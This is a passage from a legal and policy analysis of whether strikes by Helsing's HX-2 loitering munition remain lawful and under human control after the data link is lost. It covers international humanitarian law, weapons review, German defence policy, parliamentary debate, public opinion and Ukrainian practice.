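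The opposing view is that the operator approves an attack on a tank only in the circumstances shown on the screen. If a bus then stops beside it, nobody has decided that destroying the tank is worth the passengers' lives. Enemark makes this point about the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and dives on them. The Harpy has limits on time and area, but he notes that it is apparently not designed to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come near the radar. In his view, control is meaningful in time only if people have a chance to override the machine and prevent such harm.

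Even with a working link, the operator cannot stop the attack in the final seconds, because too little time is left to react and turn the drone away. This argument's premise that a working link provides that power is therefore false for those seconds. A rule requiring the operator to be able to stop the attack right up to impact would exclude every fast weapon, including an HX-2 with a perfect connection.

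A fairer test is how much link loss lengthens the time in which the operator cannot stop the attack. Suppose that even with a perfect link, the operator cannot stop the drone in its last three seconds. Losing the link during those three seconds makes no difference, but losing it 82 seconds before impact removes 79 seconds in which a person might have stopped the attack. By this test, the control exercised before link loss is enough for the end of a dive in a remote area, but not for a long approach towards a place where civilians may appear, unless the drone can protect them by itself.

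Case B is harder to justify on the basis of earlier control, because at launch the operator has not yet seen the object the drone will attack. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that when users activate the weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out, across its whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. He objects that nobody can finish checking a target the system has not yet selected. A user may know that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

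Sari thinks this leaves three ways to handle assessments that still have to be made after activation. The system can return the decision to an operator, make the assessment itself, or break off when the assessment is beyond its abilities. He considers the first option militarily self-defeating because it slows the attack. But Helsing's published procedure does return the decision to an operator, which seems workable as long as the drone can reach its operator. Once the link is lost, the drone can't do this, and Sari notes that current systems are widely thought unable to make a judgement such as weighing the passengers of a bus against the value of a tank.

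The remaining option is to break off the attack. An HX-2 might do this whenever the scene no longer matched the one the operator had approved, or when too much time had passed since the operator's last look. It would not need to identify who was in the bus. The Lieber Institute article acknowledges that a weapon programmed to break off whenever civilians or their property might suffer would abandon some attacks that a person could lawfully approve. An enemy who learned the rule could also protect a tank by parking a tractor next to it.

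## Is such a strike lawful under international humanitarian law?

No treaty bans strike drones, and no rule in force requires a weapon to stay in contact with its operator until it hits. The Polish law article *Amunicja krążąca w świetle międzynarodowego prawa humanitarnego* (2025) notes that loitering munitions have no dedicated treaty rules and attributes their disproportionate and indiscriminate use to this gap. But the general law on attacks applies to these weapons, and unlike the draft text in Geneva, it is already binding. It mostly regulates attacks rather than types of weapon, so the lawfulness of each HX-2 strike has to be judged separately.

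### Whom the rules bind

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It came into force in December 1978, and 169 states had joined by April 2010, according to ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Germany, Britain and France are parties. Ukraine and Russia are too, so the protocol governs Ukrainian strikes on Russian forces. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

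American forces still have to follow customary law, the rules that states observe in practice because they accept them as law. According to the ICRC, customary law contains rules on fighting that parallel those in the protocol, and these customary rules also apply in civil wars. The United States accepts the core of these rules but disputes some details, so for most of what follows, it makes little difference whether the HX-2's operator is German or American.

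### What the rules require

Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

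Under Article 52's two-part test, an object may be attacked only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A working tank passes because of its nature. A farmer's truck passes only in particular circumstances, such as when it is carrying ammunition. A burnt-out tank normally fails because destroying it again offers no military advantage.

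Articles 50 and 52 also require an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use. The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that national standards differ. Britain applies the presumption only if there is "substantial doubt", France requires reasonable certainty, and Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Under the Norwegian test a 60 percent likelihood would be enough, even though four in ten such attacks could hit something protected. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a mistake would do.

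The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both are judged by what was expected before the attack, so a commander who reasonably expected an empty road has not broken this rule merely because a bus appeared on it. The protocol gives no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian harm.

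Article 57 lists precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible
- decide against an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm
- cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
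- warn civilians if circumstances permit
- choose the least dangerous target if several offer a similar military advantage

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Queguiner considers these rules clear standards despite their flexible wording, which allows for inevitable mistakes.

Sari cites the British military manual, which extends these duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, down to a single soldier. An HX-2 operator who can accept or refuse a target has that discretion.

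Finally, Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly want to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do not keep fighting or try to escape. It applies if the attacker recognises, or should recognise, their condition. If a tank's crew has climbed out with their hands up, they are not a lawful target, though the tank may still be one. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who strikes the empty tank must weigh the harm to that crew, because Article 51(5)(b) mentions only civilians.

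### Case A: does the approval still hold at impact?

The ordinary rules on attacks apply to Case A, even though the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely for "locking on" to a pre-defined target. According to Sari, an operator who sends a weapon against a preselected target must verify the target before launching the attack. For the HX-2, confirmation is the equivalent of launching the attack, because the operator can still refuse until then.

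Some parts of that check go out of date faster than others. A tank that the operator identified correctly will still be a military objective by nature 82 seconds later, unless something has destroyed it. The observation that nobody is standing next to it may be out of date within seconds. In Case A, the verification will therefore usually still hold at impact, but the proportionality judgement may not.

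The judgement has to include what is likely to happen before impact. An operator who confirms a tank that will probably have reached a village by then has to weigh the expected harm in the village, even if the screen shows an empty field. But if the forecast was reasonable, the attack does not become unlawful merely because the link failed and something unlikely happened.

Verification can also fail in flight if the tracker jumps to another vehicle. Sari calls the last part of verification *individuation*, establishing that the object about to be hit is the one somebody checked. A tracker can maintain individuation only while it follows the right object. Norway's manual, which Sari cites, requires soldiers who lose sight of a person before an attack to identify that person again. The rule is about people, but the same reasoning applies to a tank that disappears behind smoke just before a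 similar vehicle emerges.

The tracker's weaknesses are therefore a legal problem as well as a technical one. The ICRC holds that even users of ordinary guided weapons must understand how the guidance responds to smoke or jamming. An HX-2 crew that knows only the advertised performance would struggle to show that it could predict where the drone would go.

### Case B: are coordinates and a description enough?

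If the drone attacks in Case B, only its software has identified the actual object. The ICRC treats such an attack as starting when a person activates the weapon, so it expects the user to have assessed every possible strike by then. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could trigger it.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and individuation. Individuation can happen only after the drone has found an object, so he concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation. If so, the ICRC's position that people must make all the legal assessments would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not accept.

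Sari argues that a machine may do some of the verifying if it meets the required standard. In his view, Article 57 addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks but does not require them to carry out every task themselves. A person has to be involved where one could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise found that states seem to agree that people may rely on autonomous functions for parts of these assessments, within limits.

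Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016) that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion in each case, and that a program following instructions fixed in advance cannot do so. On their view, a Case B strike would be unlawful even if the software had never mistaken a tractor for a tank.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* responds to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots" and argues that existing law does not make autonomous weapons unlawful as such. Cherry (2021) considers existing law sufficient if states combine it with responsible policy and practice, and points to American procedures for buying and reviewing weapons. His argument is less reassuring about an army whose procedures are weak or unknown.

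Sari's reading fits the text of Article 57 better, but it does not make most Case B strikes lawful. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft saw a working tank two minutes ago in a field from which all civilians have fled, and the drone may search only within 200 metres of where the tank was seen. A match there is good evidence that the drone has found the tank. But if the tank has had 11 minutes to move, it could be anywhere in an area of more than 90 square kilometres, and the drone might instead find a wreck beside a farmhouse.

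Proportionality is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has seen what surrounds the object and the HX-2 is not known to assess this itself. A Case B strike therefore seems defensible only where the attacker has good reason to expect no civilians near any object the drone might select. Jamming does not relax this requirement. The law requires only "feasible" checks, but a crew that cannot check enough can still call off the attack in advance by programming the drone not to strike without confirmation.

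### Case C: can a crew have a duty to stop what it cannot stop?

Suppose in Case C a bus pulls up beside the tank. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Without video, the crew may never find out about the bus. If a reconnaissance drone shows it to them, they know the attack should stop, but their command does not reach the HX-2.

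States do not read the treaty's duty to cancel or suspend an attack as requiring the impossible, although the text of that duty omits the word "feasible". The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires parties to a conflict to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A crew that cannot get a command through is therefore not in breach for failing to stop the drone, though it must still try any other channel it has.

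Something similar happened on 12 April 1999, when a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the first guided bomb was in flight, and NATO said the crew saw it less than a second before impact, too late to stop the bomb. The crew then fired a second bomb at the bridge, which also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found too little basis to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether firing the second after the train had arrived was reckless, but they recommended against investigating that one too.

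For an HX-2, the confirmation is the decision that corresponds to releasing the bomb, so Article 57(2)(a)(ii), on the choice of weapons and methods, applies at that point. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. The same should apply to the HX-2 in Case C, since the rule covers every weapon. If a crew knows that its link regularly fails during the descent and that buses use the road, it has to consider confirming later, sending up a relay aircraft or using another weapon. If no alternative is feasible, it may still attack, provided the expected harm is not excessive.

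Surrender raises the same problem. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and followed them to Ukrainian positions, but this works only if an operator can see them and respond. A crew that has lost its video cannot recognise a surrender. Article 41 therefore offers the soldiers little protection in those last seconds, unless the attackers had reason to expect a surrender when they confirmed the target.

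States have previously adopted a stricter rule, requiring some weapons to become harmless after loss of control. A 1907 convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. It also prohibited torpedoes that remained dangerous after missing. The ICRC cites the convention as a possible model for autonomous weapons, but no treaty applies that rule to drones.

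### Does the comparison with missiles and shells work?

The most common defence of a strike without a link is a comparison with fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after launch without help from the crew. As an argument, it runs:

1. Armies use shells and fire-and-forget missiles that nobody can recall.
2. These weapons are lawful.
3. An HX-2 that has lost its link does not differ from them in any legally relevant way.
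4. Its strike is therefore lawful too.

Premise 1 is true, but operators can redirect some guided weapons after launch. Israel's Spike missile, for example, can send its gunner images in flight, and the gunner can then redirect it. If an army has both weapons it can redirect and weapons it can't, the duty to choose the safer feasible method may require it to use one it can redirect.

Premise 2 is true of the weapons but not of every use of them. A gun crew that shells a crossroads full of refugees breaks the law even though its howitzer is legal. The comparison can therefore show at most that the HX-2 is a lawful *type* of weapon. Each strike must still comply with Articles 51, 52 and 57.

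Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The length of the flight matters less than whether the target can move. A howitzer shell can take a minute or more to reach a target 20 kilometres away, which is not very different from the time the HX-2 takes to fly its last 5 kilometres, and a cruise missile can fly for half an hour. But cruise missiles mostly attack bridges, bunkers and other fixed targets. A vehicle can drive into a village while the drone is following it, so the same delay is more dangerous.

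The machine's part in choosing the target is a more important difference. An ordinary shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it. In Case A, the HX-2 goes to the object the operator confirmed and can follow it if it moves, so the comparison with a shell is fair and may even favour the drone. In Case B, however, no person has chosen the object it strikes.

Sari draws this line between an anti-radar missile fired at a known radar and the Harpy, which searches for a radar to attack. The Harpy homes in on the radar's signal, which also shows that the radar is working, and breaks off if the signal stops. A camera-guided weapon that searches for vehicles has a harder task because it can identify them only by their appearance.

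Sensor-fused munitions give defenders of Case B a better precedent than the ordinary shell. These munitions, which the ICRC lists among the autonomous weapons already in use, detect a vehicle after launch and fire at it without further human approval. Each of the two submunitions in the Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shell searches about 32,000 square metres for an armoured vehicle. If armies may use that shell, they may presumably let a drone search a similar area for a few seconds. But the search area in the earlier tank example is 90 square kilometres, nearly 3,000 times as large. A gunner can know a good deal about what is in a few fields, but much less about what is in a district with roads and villages.

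The comparison therefore supports Case A, and Case C if the change was not foreseeable. It also supports a narrow version of Case B, in which the drone searches a small area that the attacker knows well. It does not support sending a drone across the countryside to find something that looks like a tank.

### A truck on a supply road

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A reconnaissance drone films soldiers loading artillery shells onto a civilian truck and follows the truck onto a supply road. An HX-2 is 5 kilometres away, and its operator expects to lose the link during the descent. The truck is driving at 30 kilometres an hour along an empty stretch. Ten people are standing at a roadside market about 700 metres ahead of it.

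The truck is a military objective because of its use, as long as the shells are on board. The evidence that they are comes from the reconnaissance video, because at 5 kilometres the HX-2's camera would probably show little more than a dot. If the reconnaissance drone lost sight of the truck under trees for ten minutes, the operator would have to ask whether the driver had unloaded it, or whether it was the same truck.

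If the operator confirms now, the drone will take at least 82 seconds to arrive, and the truck will travel about 680 metres in that time. The truck is alone on the road on the operator's screen, but at impact it will be almost beside the market. The proportionality judgement therefore has to cover the ten people there, many of whom could die if the cargo explodes. It would be hard to argue that destroying one truckload of shells justified this harm.

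The operator may not have to weigh the value of destroying the shells against the danger to civilians. In two minutes the truck will have driven a kilometre and will be about 300 metres past the market. If the drone has enough battery to wait and the road beyond is empty, Article 57 requires the operator to wait, because a later strike can gain the same advantage with far less danger to civilians. Flying closer before striking would also help, because from 1 kilometre away the drone needs about 16 seconds to reach the truck, which moves less than 140 metres in that time.

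Suppose the operator does wait and confirms the truck while the road is empty. The link then fails, so nobody can call off the drone, and 40 seconds later the truck stops behind a family's broken-down car. The confirmation was lawful if the crew had no reason to expect civilians there, even though the family may die, but it was probably unlawful if the crew had watched refugees use the road all morning.

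The result is different again if the link fails before anyone has confirmed the target and the drone is looking for "a truck". After five minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, the reported truck could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its reported position, an area of about 20 square kilometres. If there were one similar civilian truck for every two square kilometres, that area would contain about ten. Even software that recognised every truck perfectly could not reliably pick out the one carrying the shells. The ICRC gives a similar warning about weapons that search for soldiers' utility trucks, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of vehicle.

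### Who answers for a wrong strike?

A strike can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which covers intentional attacks on civilians and attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause clearly excessive harm. An operator who confirms a bus as a target, honestly believing it is an army truck, has done neither, though national criminal law or military discipline may punish carelessness. Ukraine joined the court in 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its citizens.

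Germany has had such a case, though it involved no autonomous weapon. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed only insurgents were there.

Commanders are responsible for their own orders. Under Article 86, they can also be responsible for a subordinate's violation if they had information that should have warned them and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. A commander who orders or permits an unconfirmed HX-2 attack cannot treat the drone as a disobedient subordinate, because the commander decided to launch it under those settings.

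Under Article 91, the state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty operator first, but there has to be a violation. Victims often struggle to enforce a claim. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected compensation claims from relatives of the Kunduz victims.

Helsing is not a party to the protocol, and the International Criminal Court does not try companies. An employee who deliberately helped someone commit a war crime could face prosecution, but selling a drone with an unreliable tracker would not normally count as deliberate help. A buyer might have a claim under its contract, and victims might sue under national product liability law, though suing an arms manufacturer over a wartime strike is difficult in most countries.

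Philosophers call the possible result a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the choice, or the commander, who did not make it. He also argued that punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths.

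One reply is that the commander made an earlier choice. Benedikt Bussmann, a military ethicist who joined the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall in October 2026, told the Austrian magazine trend that responsibility stays with those who launched a system knowing that they could not fully control it. He added that developers also have responsibilities, and that he would rather work out the duties of each person involved than look for a single culprit. His argument doesn't depend on his working for the arms industry. Similarly, someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they didn't choose which child it would attack.

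This reply holds only if the person knew enough about the risk. Enemark warns against making a scapegoat of someone who could neither understand what the software was doing nor intervene. A 22-year-old operator with a few weeks' training, an unclear picture and no published error rate could easily become that scapegoat. Much of the responsibility would then lie with whoever approved the training, the settings and the number of drones per operator.

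In the HX-2's normal procedure, as Helsing describes it, a person confirms the target, so the gap Sparrow had in mind doesn't arise. A more ordinary problem does, because an engineer sets a threshold, an official accepts it, a commander orders the mission and an operator confirms the target, and each can blame the others. Detailed records would help investigators determine who was responsible, but they wouldn't help in a case like that of the family by the broken-down car, whose deaths may involve no violation. For such cases, the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. No treaty requires this yet.

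### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies long before a strike. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds states that have joined the protocol, so Germany, Ukraine and Britain must each review the HX-2 if they acquire it. Helsing can supply test data but cannot do the review for them. The United States has no duty under the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes one, but American policy requires legal reviews.

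A reviewer has to know both what the drone can do and how its maker expects customers to use it. ICRC (2023) observes that most makers of loitering munitions describe an operator as controlling the release of force, while some also hint that the weapon could attack without one. Helsing's public statements contain the same ambiguity. If the reviewer assumed that an operator would always confirm the target, the review would be of little use for a drone that could also attack in Case B.

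The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets. A software update that only improved the navigation map would hardly need a new review, but one that let the HX-2 attack without confirmation clearly would. When software is updated overnight, someone has to decide by morning whether the change requires a new review.

No legal review of the HX-2 is publicly known. Fiorenza reports in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that a Bundeswehr technical centre, WTD 51, was testing the drone in July 2025, but technical tests do not establish whether a weapon is lawful. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews and most keep them confidential, so Germany, Ukraine and Britain may have reviewed the drone without disclosing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers approved a drone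 that always waits for confirmation or one that a customer can set to attack without it.

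## What human control do the governments that buy or use the drone require?

International law sets the minimum requirements, and armies often add stricter rules. The most important are the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when and against whom they may use force. With a strike drone, the army also decides which software settings its crews may choose. On a particular flight, these rules and settings matter more than the manufacturer's promises.

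The original version of the British missile Brimstone had a radar that could search for armoured vehicles after launch. The Royal Air Force could not use it in Afghanistan because the rules of engagement there required a person to choose the target, so Britain added a laser seeker to let the crew mark the target.

A buyer of the HX-2 could likewise forbid a function that the drone has, or ask for one that Helsing has so far held back. In its ethics text, Helsing leaves the ethical decisions to the democracies that buy its products.

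### Germany's wording in 2020 and 2026

In 2020 the German government told the Left party's parliamentary group that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such", along with the limits and conditions of that use (printed paper 19/19638). In particular, the decision to use lethal force had to remain with a human. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), a report for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, quotes this answer and contrasts it with a newer defence ministry document.

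*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's (BMVg) concept for artificial intelligence, took effect on 9 April 2026. The ministry writes that human control is not the same as human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires them to. How much they need to do depends on the operation, and it may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a town.

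A commander who orders a drone to destroy a tank within a certain area in the next 20 minutes is exercising control in the ministry's sense. If an operator then looks at the video and approves the attack, that is interaction as well.

The 2026 concept differs less from the government's 2020 answer than it first appears to. The German word *Einsatz*, which the government used in that answer, can mean a single use of a weapon or a whole operation. A commander who sends out a drone with a time limit and a search area has arguably decided on the *Einsatz* "as such", so the government never clearly promised that somebody would approve every target. But people could reasonably read the 2020 answer as such a promise, and the 2026 concept rules that reading out.

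The most important phrase for link loss is "whenever possible". In Case B, jamming prevents the operator from confirming the target. The ministry could conclude that the drone may attack without confirmation, or that it must not attack. The concept's expectation of more interaction near towns supports the second conclusion there, but the concept contains no rule for a broken link.

The brigade in Lithuania, which is due to receive the HX-2 first, would rarely be far from civilians. Lithuania has about 44 inhabitants per square kilometre, so the 90 square kilometres that a tank could reach during an 11-minute drone flight would on average have about 4,000 inhabitants, although many might have fled.

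The ministry also writes that people keep control over "critical decisions" and that AI supports decisions but does not make them autonomously. Neither the ministry nor Helsing, which uses the same phrase on its product page, defines "critical decisions". A footnote adds only that the principle applies to personnel management as well as the battlefield.

These principles may change in a war. According to the BMVg, ethical assessments have to account for how views about what is right shift during crises and conflicts, and the Bundeswehr may have to adapt its principles to face an enemy who does not share them. Helsing's Simon Brünjes similarly said that a full-scale war would be a different question.

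### The ministry's conditions for control

Section 3.3.5 of the concept lists the conditions under which Germany and France consider human control of weapons with autonomous functions to be "context-appropriate". Among other things, people must:

- have suitable training
- understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it
- be able to assess and monitor its reliability
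- be able to set and validate its rules of engagement
- define each mission precisely, including its aim, target types, duration and area
- ensure through testing and certification that the weapon is reliable, safe and predictable, and protect it from unwanted access
- carry out the legal weapons review
- take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon, for its settings and for any violations of humanitarian law
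- use the weapon only within a responsible human chain of command

Nothing on this list requires an operator to approve the target or to be able to stop the attack. An HX-2 crew could define a mission as "one main battle tank, within 500 metres of this crossroads, between 14:00 and 14:20". If the drone then lost its link and attacked a tank there without an operator's confirmation, the crew could still have met every condition. The Red Cross would object that nobody could supervise or deactivate the drone.

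The conditions on reliability are harder to meet. The BMVg wants the Bundeswehr to set acceptable error tolerances for its AI systems and to track mandatory figures such as accuracy and error rates. In addition to the legal weapons review, an AI system must pass a conformity check before its first use and after any substantial change. If the Bundeswehr applies these rules to the HX-2, it will have to measure how often the software proposes the wrong target, a figure that nobody has published.

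The ministry wants its standards for training and testing AI to be a binding minimum in contracts. However, Germany signed its contract with Helsing in February 2026, about six weeks before the concept took effect. It is not publicly known whether the contract contains those standards. Germany could add any that are missing if it exercises its options for further orders.

The published concept is largely based on a classified version, so the Bundeswehr may have more specific unpublished rules. The European Union's AI Act adds no rules for the HX-2, because it exempts AI systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

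### Two examples and an unanswered question

Correctiv asked the ministry what the new wording meant in practice. In a reply that Eckert published on 23 September 2026, a spokeswoman wrote that the decision to use military force remains with humans, and that how far a weapon may use "partly autonomous" functions depends on the individual case.

The ministry gave two examples. In one, a person activates a ship's defence system, which then engages incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. Navies have used such systems for decades because a missile can arrive faster than a sailor can approve each shot. In the other, to rescue isolated soldiers, a weapon fires on enemy positions without further human interaction. Soldiers call this suppressive fire, which is meant to keep the enemy from shooting back.

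Eckert rightly considers the second example more contentious. An enemy position on land can be next to an occupied house, and the people shooting from it can surrender. But if soldiers have located the positions, a person has already chosen where the weapon will fire. That makes the example closer to Case A, or to a very narrow version of Case B, than to a drone searching open country for a tank.

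The spokeswoman did not say which decisions in an attack a human must always make. According to Eckert, Germany argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is not necessary. ZDFheute's *Killerroboter* reports that Germany also supported a binding treaty before November's conference in Geneva. The two positions are compatible because the treaty Germany wanted would ban only systems completely outside human control and set conditions for other weapons with autonomous functions.

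In November a ministry spokesman was firmer, telling the Berliner Zeitung that the decision to use military force must remain with humans "without gaps", within a responsible chain of command. But the newspaper's *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* points out that he did not say whether a person has to approve every attack or whether one permission before the mission is enough. He also did not name any weapon with autonomous functions that the Bundeswehr uses or is buying.

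The Bundeswehr has been clearer about loitering munitions. In the text CPM Defence Network published after the November trials, it wrote that they engage targets after a decision by the operator. This is the strictest official German description of how the HX-2 works, but it describes a procedure, which the Bundeswehr could change without contradicting the AI concept.

### What the Bundestag has learned

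In March 2026, members of the far-right AfD asked the German government 18 questions about military AI in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Otten, Hemmelgarn and colleagues, 2026). Two of the questions named Helsing as an example of a manufacturer. The members asked whether the Bundeswehr demands source code from manufacturers to rule out hidden functions, and how Germany prevents updates abroad from turning German drone software into a fully autonomous weapon.

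The government's reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), appeared on 1 April and contained few details. On source code, the government said that contracts for key technologies include precautions. On updates abroad, it referred to export licences, which it grants case by case after considering the intended use. It did not explain what would happen if a customer changed the software after delivery.

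The AfD members also asked who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians. The government answered that it could assess this only in a specific case. They also asked whether the Bundestag would decide on the rules of engagement in detail. The government said that German forces need a parliamentary mandate for every armed operation and that the mandate sets the framework. A mandate could forbid drone attacks that no human has confirmed, but the government did not say that it would.

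In the same reply, the German government distinguished between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects only the fully autonomous ones. Hardly any weapon would belong in that class, because a person normally launches the weapon and sets its limits.

The AI concept defines a lethal autonomous weapon even more narrowly, as one intended primarily to use lethal force solely against people. The weapon must also perceive, assess, decide, act and learn from the result without any human influence or control. An HX-2 that looked for a tank and attacked it without confirmation would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition but not under this one, because it is made to destroy vehicles and is not known to learn during a flight. Germany can therefore campaign sincerely for a ban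 on "fully autonomous" weapons without giving up any function that the HX-2 is known or advertised to have.

The Bundestag's budget committee may have set a condition on autonomy when it approved the first purchase in February 2026. The dpa report *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* mentions the price, the manufacturers and plans for tens of thousands of drones, but no such condition. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a short news report would leave out most of a contract's terms.

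By November, the Bundestag's research service had raised doubts about such drones in an unpublished opinion that the Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained. It described autonomous weapons that lose their data link as a particular challenge for human control. Launching the weapon and defining its target is not sufficient control, according to the summary in Presse Augsburg's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*. It also matters whether soldiers can still intervene, for example when civilians enter the danger area. If they cannot, the service considers such attacks lawful only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas.

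The opinion is stricter than the AI concept. The ministry says less interaction may be enough in places such as the sea, whereas the research service would allow a weapon to operate without any possibility of intervention almost only in such places. By that standard, Case B would be unlawful in most of Lithuania. Even Case A could be doubtful if the link failed long before impact, although the press summaries do not show whether the opinion covers an operator who has already confirmed a particular tank. The research service advises members of parliament, and its opinions do not bind the government.

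According to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr*, the government wrote in a statement the Bundestag published on 16 November that soldiers must break off an attack immediately if an enemy surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. It added that the same law applies to drones as to other weapons. In Case C, an HX-2 crew without a link could not break off the attack. To follow the rule reliably, the crew would have to keep the time between confirmation and impact very short wherever a surrender was likely, or the drone would need software that recognises a surrender.

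Nicole Gohlke, a member of parliament for the Left, accused the government of knowingly risking violations of international law. She demanded that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, explain whether people can control the drones until impact. A few days earlier, on 12 November, the Bundestag had rejected her party's motion for a binding ban on weapons that autonomously select and attack people. Only the Greens and the Left voted for it.

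### What Germans want

German voters want human control, but they also want to protect their soldiers. *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026), a paper for the Bundeswehr think tank GIDS, reports on an online survey of 2,500 adults across Germany. The polling company Civey ran the survey between August and December 2025.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should protecting soldiers' lives take priority over concerns about autonomous systems? | 76% yes, 4% no |
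| Should people keep effective control over AI systems? | 87% yes |
| Should it be possible to trace how an AI system reached a decision? | 73% yes |
| How do you rate AI in autonomous weapons such as drones? | 27% positive, 41% negative |
| Should Germany ban AI in weapons altogether? | About a quarter yes |

When the question explicitly mentioned machines deciding by themselves to kill, support fell by about ten percentage points and opposition rose by about the same amount, which would leave roughly 17 percent in favour and 51 percent against.

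If the same people answered the questions on soldiers' lives and human control, at least 63 percent agreed with both. Masuhr and Schaal call this a paradox, because more autonomy can make robotic weapons more effective but can conflict with human control. The conflict is less sharp for the HX-2, because its operator sits far from the target and is in no more danger if the drone requires a confirmation. But that requirement can endanger other soldiers if it prevents the drone from attacking a tank that then fires at them.

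The survey cannot establish which rule Germans would choose. Masuhr and Schaal acknowledge that respondents may have understood "human control" differently, and they recommend that future surveys ask about the protection of civilians. Respondents might reject the ministry's distinction between control and interaction if they imagined an operator approving every target, but accept it if they imagined a commander setting limits. A change of wording shifted the results by several times the stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

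### Ukraine

Ukraine has used Helsing's drones far more than anyone else, but it has not published a detailed rule on attacks after link loss comparable to the German concept. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian drone specialist, said in the same report that military leaders then prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, but that this could change.

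Ukrainian units do, however, widely use autonomous terminal guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets in about 70 to 80 percent of attempts, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually flown ones. This difference explains why Ukraine would not want to require a link to the pilot until impact. Many of these drones follow a target that a pilot has selected (Case A).

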